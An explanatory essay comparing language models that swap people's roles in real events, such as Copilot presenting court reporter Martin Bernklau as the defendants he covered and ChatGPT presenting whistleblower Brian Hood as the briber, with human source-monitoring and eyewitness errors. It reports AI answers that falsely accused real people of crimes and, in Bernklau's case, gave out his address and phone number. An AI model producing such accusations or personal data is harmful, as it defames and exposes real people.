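# Role reversal in language models compared with human source-monitoring errors

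## What role reversal is and where it has happened

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer a question about a real event by naming the right people but giving them the wrong roles. Such an error is a role reversal. For example, a model may describe a reporter who covered a trial as the defendant, or say that the employee who exposed a bribery scheme paid the bribes. People make similar mistakes. A witness may identify an innocent bystander as the robber, and most adults have at some time credited a story to the wrong friend. Psychologists explain many of these mistakes as failures of source monitoring, the processes by which a person judges where a memory or belief came from. If the two kinds of error share a cause, techniques that help witnesses might also help models, but there is no particular reason to expect this if the errors only look alike.

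### The reporter and the whistleblower

The fullest public record concerns Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who covered trials at the Tübingen district court for decades. By 2024 he was writing about culture on his own blog, and he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it would present his articles. The AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau* entry dates the incident to 16 August 2024.

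heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes a Copilot answer that described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau from the Tübingen/Calw district who was charged with abusing children and wards, and who had confessed in court and shown remorse. In a television report translated by the video platform alugha, Bernklau read out another answer, which described him as a 37-year-old drug addict from Rastatt with a criminal record, an escapee and a hostage-taker. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that a further answer described him as a mortician who exploited grieving women. When he asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot confirmed that he was a father and added that it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. Copilot also gave his real address, his telephone number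 and a route to his home.

Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick (2024), in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*, quote Bernklau's explanation: "They were all court cases I wrote about." The details support this. One person cannot be both 54 and 37, and the ages, districts and confessions look like those of separate defendants in separate trials. Most of each story seems to have stayed the same while one name changed.

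Bernklau filed a criminal complaint. The public prosecutor's office in Tübingen declined to bring charges, reasoning that no real person had written the accusations and so nobody had committed a crime. A data protection official at the Bavarian state office then contacted Microsoft, and the false answers disappeared, but they came back after about three days. Bernklau hired a lawyer, who sent a cease-and-desist letter and, he says, got no reaction. By November 2024 Copilot and ChatGPT no longer returned anything for his name. He thinks the companies blocked it because they could not remove the false information from the models. heise online points out the drawback that such a block removes everything about the person, true or false.

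Brian Hood's case is a year older and simpler. Hood worked at a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of Australia, where he helped expose the payment of bribes to foreign officials. The Victorian Supreme Court commended his courage (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2024). By early 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that members of the public alerted him to what ChatGPT was producing about him. According to Sands' *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (2023), ChatGPT's version was that Hood had paid bribes to foreign officials, pleaded guilty and received a prison sentence. He prepared to sue OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, but later dropped the case. He told The Courier, a local newspaper, that an average person could not afford a defamation action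 in the Supreme Court.

In Hood's case, the whistleblower and the briber were both involved in the scandal, and news articles about it state explicitly who was which. Bernklau had no part in the crimes. His only connection to them was his byline on articles about other people. Readers easily tell the reporter from the people he writes about because they know what a byline is for, but the text rarely spells out the distinction.

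### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The clearest later case also involves a byline. In 2025 the *Sydney Morning Herald* credited a graphic designer by name for illustrating an article about Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who went missing in 1970. A member of parliament had named the alleged murderer under parliamentary privilege. Google's AI summary then combined the designer's name with the child's and presented the designer as the alleged murderer (UTS, 2026). Google quickly corrected the summary.

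A lawsuit by Jimmy Keene may involve another role reversal. Keene went from prison to helping the FBI, and the television miniseries *Black Bird* tells his story. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of defamation cases about AI output, he alleges that Google's AI described him as a convicted murderer serving a life sentence. Keene had helped the FBI against a suspected serial killer with a life sentence, so the AI may well have given Keene that man's role in the story. Because this is an inference from an allegation, the role reversal is probable but not confirmed.

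Counting cases this way is a poor guide to how often the error occurs. People find these answers when they look up their own names or somebody warns them, and few have the money or patience to pursue the matter. Most of the AI defamation cases that have reached the courts involve a different kind of error.

### What counts as a role reversal

Suppose the sources on an event *e* say that person *a* had role *r* in it and person *b* had role *s*. A role reversal is an answer that keeps *e* and *a* but gives *a* the role *s*. In a complete exchange, the answer would also give *b* the role *r*, but public cases seldom show this second change. For example, Copilot attributed a Tübingen defendant's crime to a journalist and left the defendant out, and no report describes it calling the defendant a journalist. To cover bylines, roles include those of the people who made the text, so "wrote the article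 about *e*" counts as a value of *r*.

Three other errors can yield an equally damaging sentence.

ChatGPT invented a crime when it produced an answer in which Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had killed his own children. The digital rights group Noyb states, in a complaint that the AI Incident Database records, that Holmen has never been accused or convicted of any crime. This was not a role reversal, because there was no real event whose roles the model could have swapped. The case of the American radio host Mark Walters is less clear because it involved a real lawsuit, between a gun-rights foundation and the attorney general of Washington state. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about the lawsuit, the output described Walters as a man accused of embezzling from the foundation. But Walters had no role in the lawsuit that the model could have confused with another.

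**AI systems can merge two people with similar names.** Jeffery Battle is an aerospace expert who teaches at a university. Jeffrey Battle, whose first name is spelled differently, is a convicted terrorist. Microsoft's Bing search, with ChatGPT built in, treated them as one person. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh describes an answer that began with Jeffery Battle's career and went on, with a "however", to the other man's conviction. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes the part that was false about Jeffery, an eighteen-year sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. Every role in the answer belonged to a man called Battle, so a system that tracked roles perfectly could still confuse the two men. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac's claim against Google seems to involve the same kind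 of error, although reports differ on whether the other man shared his full name or only his surname. Search Engine Journal reports that a First Nation cancelled one of MacIsaac's concerts after seeing an AI summary that listed him as a sex offender.

**The correct role with a wrong detail.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Sergii Grybniak with fraud and with selling unregistered securities. A federal court ruled against him on registration. On fraud, it found that the facts were in dispute, and the parties settled without an admission. He then sued Google and X over AI-generated claims that a federal court had held him responsible for securities fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) concludes from the documents that the AI output seems right about the SEC's view but wrong about the court's ruling. The output correctly kept Grybniak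 as the defendant but changed the outcome of one charge.

The distinctions matter because each error requires a different check. Searching for any record of the crime exposes an invented event, and comparing spellings or birth dates distinguishes the two Battles. Neither check would catch the error about Hood, because the scandal was real, he was the right Brian Hood, and his name appears throughout the coverage. A reader would have to find a description of what he did.

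### The parts of a language model

To follow a role from such a sentence into an answer, a reader needs a few terms.

A model processes text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, so an unusual surname may take up several. Its **weights** are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts the next token of a text well. Training on a large body of text leaves traces of its content in the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. The **context** is everything the model receives as input when it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents a user has pasted in, and anything a search tool has added. A fact about Brian Hood can reach an answer from either the weights or the context. Producing it from the weights is called factual recall.

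Inside the model each token has a vector, a long list of numbers called the **residual stream**. The model is a stack of layers, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. For one token, in simplified form,

*x*(next layer) = *x* + *attention output* + *feed-forward output*,

where the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately and the attention part brings in information from other tokens. An **attention head** is one unit of the attention part, and a layer has many. For each token a head computes a score for that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and copies over a mixture of information in those proportions. In the sentence "Anna reported Boris", a head working at "Boris" can draw on "reported", so that the vector for "Boris" comes to carry something like "the person somebody reported". A link of that kind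 between a person and a role is a **binding**. After the last layer, the vector at the final token determines a probability for every possible next token. The model emits one, appends it to the context, and repeats the whole computation.

That repetition probably accounts for some of the detail in the answers about Bernklau. Once the words "Martin Bernklau was accused" are in the context, they are input for everything that follows, and a confession and remorse are likely continuations of a sentence about an accused man. A single wrong role assignment early in the answer can lead the model to generate a whole biography consistent with it.

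### Three routes to the same wrong sentence

The sentence "Bernklau abused children" could come about in three ways, and the finished sentence looks the same whichever of them produced it.

The *prompt route* starts from text that the user provides. For example, a user pastes in a trial report with Bernklau's byline and asks for a summary. The context contains the correct roles, but the model either fails to infer them from the grammar and layout, or infers them and then loses the link between name and role before it writes the name.

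On the *search route*, a tool fetches web pages and places parts of them in the context. The computation is then the same as on the prompt route, but the material is usually worse. It may consist of short extracts from several pages, in which a byline can sit next to a headline about a crime while the sentence that names the defendant is missing. The Sydney illustrator's case took this route, since Google's AI summaries draw on search results. So did a case in Munich, where a regional court issued a temporary injunction against Google in 2026, which Google says it will appeal. Google's AI summary had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, citing a law firm's warning notice that, according to UTS, was about a different company. The publishers had no part in that company's affairs, so the case is closely related to role reversal but not an instance of it. It does show an accusation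 moving from one name to another between a page and its summary. According to the judgment, available through the Bavarian state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2026), individual passages of such a summary carry a link symbol that opens the relevant search results, so readers can check the passage against the pages.

On the *recall route*, the context contains nothing relevant, and the model draws both the name and the role from its weights. Even if the training text stated the role correctly many times, the model may fail to retrieve it from the question as worded. One documented example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. ChatGPT's answers about Hood very probably came by this route, because the public version in early 2023 did not search the web.

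Public reports of the Bernklau case do not establish which route the answers took. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), computing lecturer Simon Thorne argues for recall. He reasons that Bernklau's articles were presumably in the training data, so the most probable words around his name concerned crimes. Nobody outside the companies has seen the data. (The article is also wrong about Walters, who did not win his suit; Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.) Even if Thorne is right about the data, his explanation covers only part of the error. An association between Bernklau's name and a set of crimes predicts that an answer about him will mention abuse and fraud. It does not explain why he appears as the defendant, since the same association would fit a correct sentence about the reporter who covered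 those trials.

Copilot could also search the web. In a broadcast on Dailymotion, a speaker describes it as the AI platform attached to Bing, and Bernd Korz, the founder of alugha, said in the German television report that Microsoft combines Bing results with ChatGPT. After the story broke, The Decoder's writer asked Copilot about Bernklau. The answer drew on a report by the broadcaster SWR and correctly described him as a man whom an AI system had falsely labelled a criminal. So by then Copilot was fetching pages about him, and it identified his role correctly when a page stated it outright. This one later query cannot show what Copilot fetched on the day Bernklau typed in his name, and neither can the strange sources it turned up, which included a video of the Nuremberg trials.

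The three-day disappearance doesn't show which route produced the error either. Retraining a large model takes far longer than that, so the temporary change was probably outside the weights, perhaps in an output filter or the search results. A filter would hide an error from any of the routes. Asking the same question with search switched off, and then again with one of his articles pasted in, would have been more informative. No published account describes anyone doing this before the name became unsearchable.

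### Looking inside

Unlike outside users, researchers who have a model's weights can record and alter its internal vectors while it runs. They mostly do this on openly available models. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could have done it with Copilot.

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to extract one piece of information from these internal activations. A researcher might collect the residual stream at the second name in thousands of sentences like "Anna reported Boris" and "Anna was reported by Boris", then train the probe to predict whether that person did the reporting. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that point in the model, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to write an answer.

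Researchers test whether an activation affects a model's answers by changing it. In **patching**, they run the model on two inputs, such as "Anna reported Boris" and "Boris reported Anna", and copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the answer to "Who made the report?" flips from Boris to Anna, that activation helps to determine the answer. In **steering**, they shift an activation in a chosen direction, such as the average difference between the vectors for people who report and people who are reported, and observe how the answers change. Together, these methods can distinguish a model that never represented who did what from one that represented it correctly but still produced the wrong name, two faults that would need different repairs.

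### Hallucination or confabulation

Most news reports of these cases use the term "hallucination". Jessica Heesen, an AI expert in the German television report, explains it as fictitious content that has nothing to do with the truth. That definition fits an invented murder but describes role reversal poorly, because almost everything in the answers about Bernklau seems to have been true of some real person.

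In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, such as a voice when nobody is speaking. A chatbot answering a typed question does not perceive anything in that sense. Mainly for this reason, some researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, prefer "confabulation", which means a false statement presented as fact without intent to deceive. The Decoder offers a blunter term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work, "soft bullshit", for speech that is indifferent to truth. Frankfurt's concept concerns a speaker's attitude, so it does not explain how a particular name ended up beside a particular crime.

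"Confabulation" cannot replace the narrower term because it covers Holmen's invented crime as well as Hood's reversed role. It is also a medical term for a symptom of brain damage, whereas a model that produces a role reversal is usually working as built. Confabulation occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows severe thiamine deficiency, most often after years of heavy drinking. It also occurs in patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes from a burst aneurysm. Someone who has been in hospital for weeks may answer a question about yesterday with a calm and detailed account of a day at the office. The patient is not lying, and is often remembering a real day from years earlier but placing it at the wrong time. For that reason, some psychologists treat confabulation as an extreme failure of source monitoring, produced by much the same mechanisms as the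 ordinary mistakes of healthy people.

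## How people judge where a memory came from

Psychologists can treat confabulation as an extreme case of an ordinary mistake about where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard explanation of that mistake. It applies the source-monitoring framework to eyewitness errors, to readers who take fiction for fact, and to cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes someone else's idea for a new one of their own.

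### How the judgment works

According to the framework, people infer a memory's source from the features they retrieve, usually without noticing that they are doing so. The memory has no label that names its source, so someone who remembers that the local pharmacy is closing does not also retrieve a note that reads "from Anna, on Tuesday".

The process starts during the event itself. A conversation with Anna has a place, a voice, a topic, a mood and whatever the listener was thinking at the time, and the listener remembers only some of these. Memory must also bind these details to each other, or the listener may later recall Anna's voice and the news about the pharmacy without knowing that they belong together. In an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell give the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe, a central role in this binding.

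Later, a question or a chance reminder brings back some of a memory's features. These may include perceptual details, such as a colour or the pitch of a voice, as well as the time and place, the person's emotions at the time, and the meaning of what happened. They may also include traces of the mental work that produced the memory, such as the effort of picturing a scene or reasoning toward a conclusion.

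The person then compares the memory with what memories from each possible source are usually like. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a news story remembered with sound but no pictures, which probably came from the radio rather than television. Researchers describe this comparison in two ways. The person may weigh each feature as evidence for or against a source and add up the results, or may match the whole memory against earlier memories whose source is known. In either case, people can require more or less evidence before they settle on a source.

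This process can produce errors even when it is working normally. Memories of real events are usually more vivid than memories of dreams, but not always, and a person who relies on vividness will misjudge the exceptions. Johnson and Mitchell treat it as a basic tenet that correct and incorrect source judgments come from the same mechanisms. False memories have less perceptual detail on average, but this difference is more useful to a researcher comparing hundreds of ratings than to a witness judging a single memory.

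### Heuristic and systematic judgments

Most source judgments are heuristic. They are fast and effortless, and they rely on whatever features come to mind first. Systematic judgments are slower and use more information. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that weekend. The memory is still as vivid, but the person now has a reason to reject it.

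People are more likely to check a memory's source carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. Someone chatting about an old scandal will probably go with the name that comes to mind, whereas someone about to repeat the accusation in print has a reason to stop and check. Goals, biases and beliefs about one's own memory affect both fast and slow judgments. People make more errors when they are rushed or distracted during the judgment, presumably in part because they can then make only fast judgments. Slow judgments can also be wrong, since they depend on other memories that have sources of their own. The person who remembers Frank's trip, for example, could have the wrong weekend.

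### Telling what one heard from what one imagined

The framework grew out of a narrower theory of reality monitoring, the term Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used in 1981 for how people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they thought, imagined or dreamed. *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988) illustrates the theory with the example of watching a film. The memory usually includes where and when the person watched it and how particular scenes looked. The memory of a pure fantasy has less of this information and more traces of the mental work of making it up.

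Given these differences, an imagined event should be harder to tell from a perceived one if the two are alike in sensory detail or if imagining it took little effort.

In *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) tested the prediction about sensory detail. Their 24 students listened to a lab assistant say some words and imagined others. One group imagined saying the words in their own voice. A second group imagined them in the voice of another assistant, whom they had heard read a short paragraph, and a third group in the voice of the assistant who was speaking. After about three minutes of conversation, the students took a surprise memory test on 60 words, half of them new. For each word, they decided whether they had heard it, had imagined it, or it was new.

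| Voice in which people imagined words | People | Old and new words told apart | Origin correct | Imagined words called "heard" | Heard words called "imagined" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 8 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Another assistant's | 9 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| The speaker's | 7 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

"Origin correct" is the share of correctly recognised old words that a person assigned to the right origin, so guessing would give about 0.5. The groups did not differ significantly in telling old words from new ones, so forgetting the words cannot explain the drop in origin scores. Students who imagined words in the speaker's voice said they had heard 44% of those words and correctly called only 34% of them imagined. Mistaking heard words for imagined ones remained rare.

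The groups were small, with seven to nine people each, but a second experiment showed the same pattern. In it, 15 women each imagined some words in their own voice and others in the voice of a speaker on tape. The origin score was 0.75 for words in their own voice and 0.64 for words in the speaker's.

Johnson and colleagues take the effect of voice as evidence against the idea that memory stores a simple tag, "heard" or "imagined", which people sometimes lose. If it did, the voice a person imagined should make no difference, yet it made a large one. This is an argument against a system that has only tags, but it doesn't exclude a mixed system in which people use a tag when they have one and other features when they don't, because voice would matter there too.

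Finke and colleagues used abstract shapes to test the prediction about effort. Students found it easier to complete half a shape in their minds when its left and right sides mirrored each other than when its top and bottom did. Another 96 students then saw some shapes whole and others only as halves. With the easy shapes, those who had imagined the missing halves were worse than a control group at remembering which shapes they had seen whole. With the harder shapes, imagining made no difference. People probably retain some memory of the effort, which they can later use to recognize that they imagined part of the shape. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that the easy shapes may instead have produced better mental images.

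Readers fill in many details this way without effort. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often remember hearing that he broke it. Something similar could happen with roles. A reader who sees a man's name in an article about bribery may assume that he is a suspect and later remember reading that he was one. The experiments with words and shapes make this plausible but did not test it.

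### What makes errors more likely

**Similar sources.** People confuse two sources more often when the sources are alike. In the voice experiment, people who imagined the speaker's voice made nearly four times as many "heard" errors as those who imagined their own. Similarity between individual items can also cause errors. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to say they had seen an imaginary object if it looked like, or was related in meaning to, something they had actually seen.

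In such cases, people may attach details of one event to their memory of another. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017) describes a brain-imaging study of these errors by O'Neill and Diana. The parahippocampal cortex, an area associated with retrieving context, was more active during errors with borrowed details than during true memories. The hippocampus was more active during correct source memories. O'Neill and Diana concluded that people had retrieved real details without the link to the event they came from. The details in such a memory can be rich and mostly accurate, as those in Copilot's answers about Bernklau seem to have been, but still be linked to the wrong person.

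The evidence on divided attention is less consistent than summaries of the field suggest. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* lists poor attention during learning among the factors that damage memory for sources more than memory for items. Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024), in *Who Said What?*, found the reverse. They asked 102 students and university staff to play a police interviewer and watch five women describe the same assault in a nightclub. Half also had to think of follow-up questions and write them down. Afterwards everyone answered 20 questions about details that only one witness had mentioned, and then said which witness had mentioned each one.

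The extra task reduced accuracy on the details from 83% to 77%. Accuracy on the witnesses fell only from 43% to 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. This drop may have been small because the task was not very demanding. Participants rated their mental load at 58 out of 100 with it and 51 without it. Writing a question for a particular witness may also have made her more memorable. The low scores in both groups are probably more informative than the gap between them. Guessing among five witnesses would give 20%. Participants did only about twice as well, even though they had watched the interviews minutes earlier and had photographs of the witnesses in front of them. Hanway and colleagues suggest that this is because the women were alike in age, sex and ethnicity and told overlapping stories, but the study had no group of dissimilar witnesses for comparison.

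**Delay.** Kleider, Pezdek and colleagues (2008), in *Schema‐driven source misattribution errors*, found that over two days people increasingly credited an action to whichever actor fitted the stereotype. Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, planned to test people's memory of simple on-screen actions after two weeks, but moved the test to the next day because pilot participants did no better than chance after the longer delay. By itself, the pilot result shows only that people forget, since they may have forgotten the actions as well as who performed them.

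**Ageing.** *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* reports that memory for sources declines more with age than memory for items. Kersten, Earles and Brymer (2021) found in *Effects of Age and Self-Performance on Memory* that older adults are also worse than young adults at remembering which of several actors performed an action. These errors may partly come from trouble evaluating memories, because poor source memory in old age often accompanies poor scores on tests of frontal-lobe function. But binding items to their sources seems to suffer as well. In a study that Mitchell and MacPherson summarise, older people with more education did better on the frontal tests but were no better protected against the decline in memory for associations. In another study they summarise, older people could improve their source memory by deliberately making up a phrase or mental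 image to connect an item with its source.

The framework explains clinical confabulation mainly as a failure to evaluate memories. The patient who describes spending yesterday at the office has frontal lobe damage that impairs the checks that would rule the memory out, such as noticing the hospital bed. In memory tests, another patient with right frontal damage repeatedly accepted new items as ones from the study list, whereas people with amnesia typically forget items that were on it. In one study, patients with damage to both parietal lobes, which lie further back, judged sources as accurately as healthy people did but felt less sure of their answers.

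### "Who told me this?" and "who did this?"

A person can misremember where a memory came from and still remember its content correctly, or the reverse. Suppose Clara tells a colleague that Anna reported Boris to the police. If the colleague later says "Daniel told me that Anna reported Boris", that is a source error, but the event is correct. If the colleague says "Clara told me that Boris reported Anna", the source is correct, but the content is wrong because the roles are reversed.

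Many psychologists nevertheless use "source monitoring" for both remembering who said something and remembering who did something. This is reasonable, because the framework has always defined sources broadly. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* lists people, locations, font colours and study lists as sources. If a word's colour can be its source, the person who performed an action can be the source of that action, since that person is part of the context in which the witness saw it. On this reading, a witness who remembers a punch but attributes it to the wrong man has made the same kind of mistake as a listener who remembers a joke but attributes it to the wrong friend.

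Some evidence supports treating them alike. Neszmélyi and Pfister found that people mistook another agent's actions for their own as often as they made the opposite mistake. This fits the view that the two sources are confused because they are similar, not that people have a special tendency to claim others' actions. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* also attributes errors in both directions to similarity, since performed and watched actions involve the same body parts and similar movements. Binding failures also affect memory for more than who said what. *Children’s ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* describes children who could recall details from three out of four similar occasions but often assigned a detail to the wrong one.

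The case against treating role reversal as a source-monitoring error rests on a narrower definition of source memory. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* defines source memory as memory for where, when or how a person acquired a piece of information, and contrasts it with memory for the focal event. Who hit whom is surely part of the focal event. A witness who reverses the roles may still know that she saw the fight herself, from across the street, on Friday night.

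In a brain imaging study, *Comparison of the neural correlates of encoding item-item and item-context associations*, Wong, de Chastelaine and Rugg (2013) showed people a picture on the left or right of a screen, followed by a word. They later tested whether people remembered which word went with the picture and which side the picture had been on. Successfully learning the pairs went with activity in several areas of the cortex, including much of the left inferior frontal gyrus, while successfully learning the side went with activity only in the right fusiform cortex. So the brain may not treat every association as an item plus its context. This is weak evidence about roles, however, because a picture and a word on a screen don't do anything to each other.

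A more serious difficulty is that context alone cannot settle who played which role. In the experiments on performed and observed actions, each action has one actor, and the participant only has to say which of two people it was. When Anna reports Boris, both belong to the event, so even a perfect memory of who was involved doesn't settle who reported whom. The witness also needs to remember a link with a direction, from the person who acts to the person acted upon. The features that source monitoring relies on are some help if she watched it happen, since she may remember Anna's voice at the police desk. They are almost no help to someone who read about it, who can learn the roles only from the sentence. Both names came from the same article, in the same type, at the same moment, so neither is more vivid or better placed in time than the other.

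Of the two best-known cases from the first section, the framework therefore fits Bernklau's better than Hood's. Bernklau's byline identified him as the source of the stories, but Copilot named him as the person who did what they described. A person who made that mistake would have remembered his name but forgotten that it was the source's, which is close to what source-monitoring researchers study. Hood's role was part of the story itself, so a reader could remember exactly which newspaper had covered the bribery scandal, and on what day, and still not know whether Hood had paid the bribes or exposed them.

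## How people remember the wrong person doing something

Someone who wrongly remembers Brian Hood paying the bribes has the right man and the right scandal but attributes someone else's action to him. Memory researchers call this kind of mistake a conjunction error, which means mistaking a new combination of familiar parts for one encountered before. In some experiments, people claim to recognise a face that combines features from two faces they studied. In others, people watch clips of individuals performing actions such as stirring oatmeal or cutting a string, and later often think they have already seen a clip in which one of those individuals does what another one did.

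In *False recollection of the role played by an actor in an event*, Kersten, Earles and Upshaw (2013) filmed people in pairs to see whether participants would also swap two roles within one event when remembering it.

### Two people in one event

The participants were 32 students aged 18 to 22 and 32 healthy, well-educated people aged 60 to 87. They watched clips, each about six seconds long, of two young women playing different parts in one activity. One woman might put a jacket on the other, paint her fingernails, or hold a dustpan for her. Each participant saw 48 events with 96 different women, and saw half of the events once and half three times.

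After an average of ten to fifteen minutes, participants watched 60 new clips. One woman in each clip was a stranger, and participants knew they could ignore her. They had to say whether the other woman had played the same role before, and how sure they were.

Suppose one clip showed Anna putting a jacket on Clara, and another showed Dora holding a dustpan for Eva. In a same-event exchange, Clara now puts a jacket on a stranger, while in an exchange between events, it is Dora who puts the jacket on the stranger. Participants knew that some women would return in the opposite role, and that the correct answer was then "no".

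The table gives the percentage of clips that people accepted, with the percentage they were "absolutely sure" about in brackets.

| Clip in the test | Young, event seen once | Young, seen three times | Older, seen once | Older, seen three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same woman, same role | 55 (18) | 71 (41) | 55 (10) | 69 (22) |
| Same-event exchange | 43 (15) | 32 (15) | 48 (7) | 40 (12) |
| Exchange between events | 34 (8) | 25 (8) | 41 (5) | 39 (6) |
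| New woman, familiar action | 33 (5) | 20 (8) | 33 (5) | 28 (5) |

The task was hard enough that young adults rejected nearly half of the clips they had seen once, so 43% is not an estimate of how often people reverse the roles in an event that mattered to them. They accepted only 6% of clips in which both the woman and the action were new, so they were not just saying "yes" to everything.

The figures in brackets are more worrying for anyone who relies on a witness's confidence. For events seen once, young adults were absolutely sure about 18% of the true clips and 15% of the same-event exchanges. For events seen three times, they were absolutely sure about 41% of the true clips and still 15% of the exchanges. Confidence was therefore a reasonable guide only when people had seen the event several times.

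### A wrong link or a feeling of familiarity

Kersten and colleagues designed the two kinds of exchange to separate two explanations of conjunction errors.

Reinitz and Hannigan propose that people form a wrong link. In their face experiments, people were especially likely to accept a mixed face if its features came from two faces shown on the screen together. A person with both faces in mind at once may link a feature of one to a feature of the other. Similarly, someone who watches Anna put a jacket on Clara has both women and both roles in mind, and may link Clara to the wrong role. When they later see Clara with a jacket in her hands, they recall this link and seem to remember seeing her put it on someone. If this explanation is right, people should mistake who did what more often when the two people were in the same event than when they were in different events, and should feel sure of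 these same-event mistakes.

Jones and Jacoby explain the error by familiarity, without requiring a wrong link. Clara and the act of putting on a jacket are both familiar, and a person who cannot recall where either came from may take the combined feeling as a sign of having seen Clara put on a jacket. Dora putting on a jacket is just as familiar, so both kinds of exchange should fool people equally often.

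The comparison favoured the explanation that people link an action to the wrong person. Across both age groups, people accepted same-event exchanges 6 percentage points more often than exchanges between events. Nearly all of this difference came from "absolutely sure" answers rather than "pretty sure" or "just guessing" ones.

The older adults' results supported the familiarity explanation. Older adults accepted more exchanges of both kinds than young adults did, but the additional answers were "pretty sure" or "just guessing", and they were no more likely to be absolutely sure. This counts against a theory that older people are especially prone to vivid false memories, although Kersten and colleagues acknowledge that the older adults may have rated their confidence cautiously because they worried about failing memory.

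Errors fell in both groups after three viewings, which is hard to explain by familiarity alone. Repetition makes the women and the actions more familiar, so people should be more likely to accept exchanges, as Kersten and colleagues had expected in the older group. People who have seen Clara receive a jacket three times can presumably recall this and use it to reject a clip in which she puts one on somebody else. They seem to rely on familiarity mainly when they lack such a memory.

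Most of the 43% probably reflects recognition of the action without a good memory of who performed it. Young adults accepted a third of the clips in which a stranger performed an action they had seen once (last row of the table). Replacing the stranger with a woman from another event added one point, and replacing her with the other woman from the same event added nine more. The effect of both women having been in the same event therefore accounts for about a tenth of all answers. That effect is proportionally larger among "absolutely sure" answers, which rose from 5% for strangers to 8% for a woman from another event and 15% for the other woman from the same event.

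A very strong feeling of familiarity could also make someone sure. To check this, Kersten and colleagues repeated the experiment with 152 undergraduates, this time without the confidence ratings. They asked participants who accepted a clip whether they could recall the earlier moment, for example as an image of the woman doing the action, or whether the clip only felt familiar.

These students accepted fewer clips of every kind than the young adults in the first experiment, perhaps because they could no longer answer "just guessing". For events seen once, they accepted 40% of the true clips, 27% of the same-event exchanges and 23% of the exchanges between events. Averaged over once-seen and repeated events, the gap between the two kinds of exchange was 3 percentage points, and it appeared only among people who said they remembered the moment, not among those who reported only familiarity.

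The second experiment therefore replicated the effect, but the effect was half as large and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result supports the idea that wrong links contribute to role reversals in memory, but not that they are the main source.

Kersten and colleagues suggest that people who made this error had recollected most of the event correctly. They had stored what both women looked like and what both roles were, but not which woman had which role. Clara and the jacket are each a good reminder of the original clip, so a test clip that contains both is likely to bring it to mind, but with the women's roles mixed up. The researchers compare this to a known error in perception, in which someone who glimpses a red circle and a blue square reports a blue circle.

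### Bystanders who become culprits

Long before these experiments, psychologists knew a forensic version of this error called unconscious transference, in which a witness attributes a crime to an innocent person who is familiar from elsewhere or who was present when it happened. In the classic demonstration, from 1974, Robert Buckhout staged an attack on a professor in front of a class of 141 students while a bystander stood nearby. Seven weeks later the witnesses looked at six photographs. Only 40% chose the attacker, and 25% chose the bystander, as did the professor.

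If the 60% who did not choose the attacker had split evenly among the other five photographs, at most 12% would have chosen each one. About twice that many chose the bystander, so his presence at the scene very probably made people more likely to choose him.

*Blame Conformity* (Thorley, 2015) summarises two explanations by Ross, Ceci and colleagues, either of which fits Buckhout's percentages. They roughly match the two explanations of conjunction errors. A witness may not consciously remember the bystander but find his photograph familiar, and assume that a familiar face in a line-up must be the attacker's. Or the witness may remember both men and mix up the two memories.

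Other evidence suggests that witnesses seldom mix up the roles of the people involved when the crime stands out. Kersten and colleagues point out that the few earlier studies of memory for roles within an event found little sign of such errors. Those studies used a purse snatching, or a person who asked for twenty dollars in quarters, and witnesses may have had no trouble telling such acts apart from everything else they saw. Kersten and colleagues instead showed people 48 clips of similar young women performing unremarkable acts. Someone who reads about one bribery scandal is more like the purse-snatching witnesses, while a regular reader of court reports, who has hundreds of defendants, lawyers and witnesses to keep apart, is more like the people who watched the clips.

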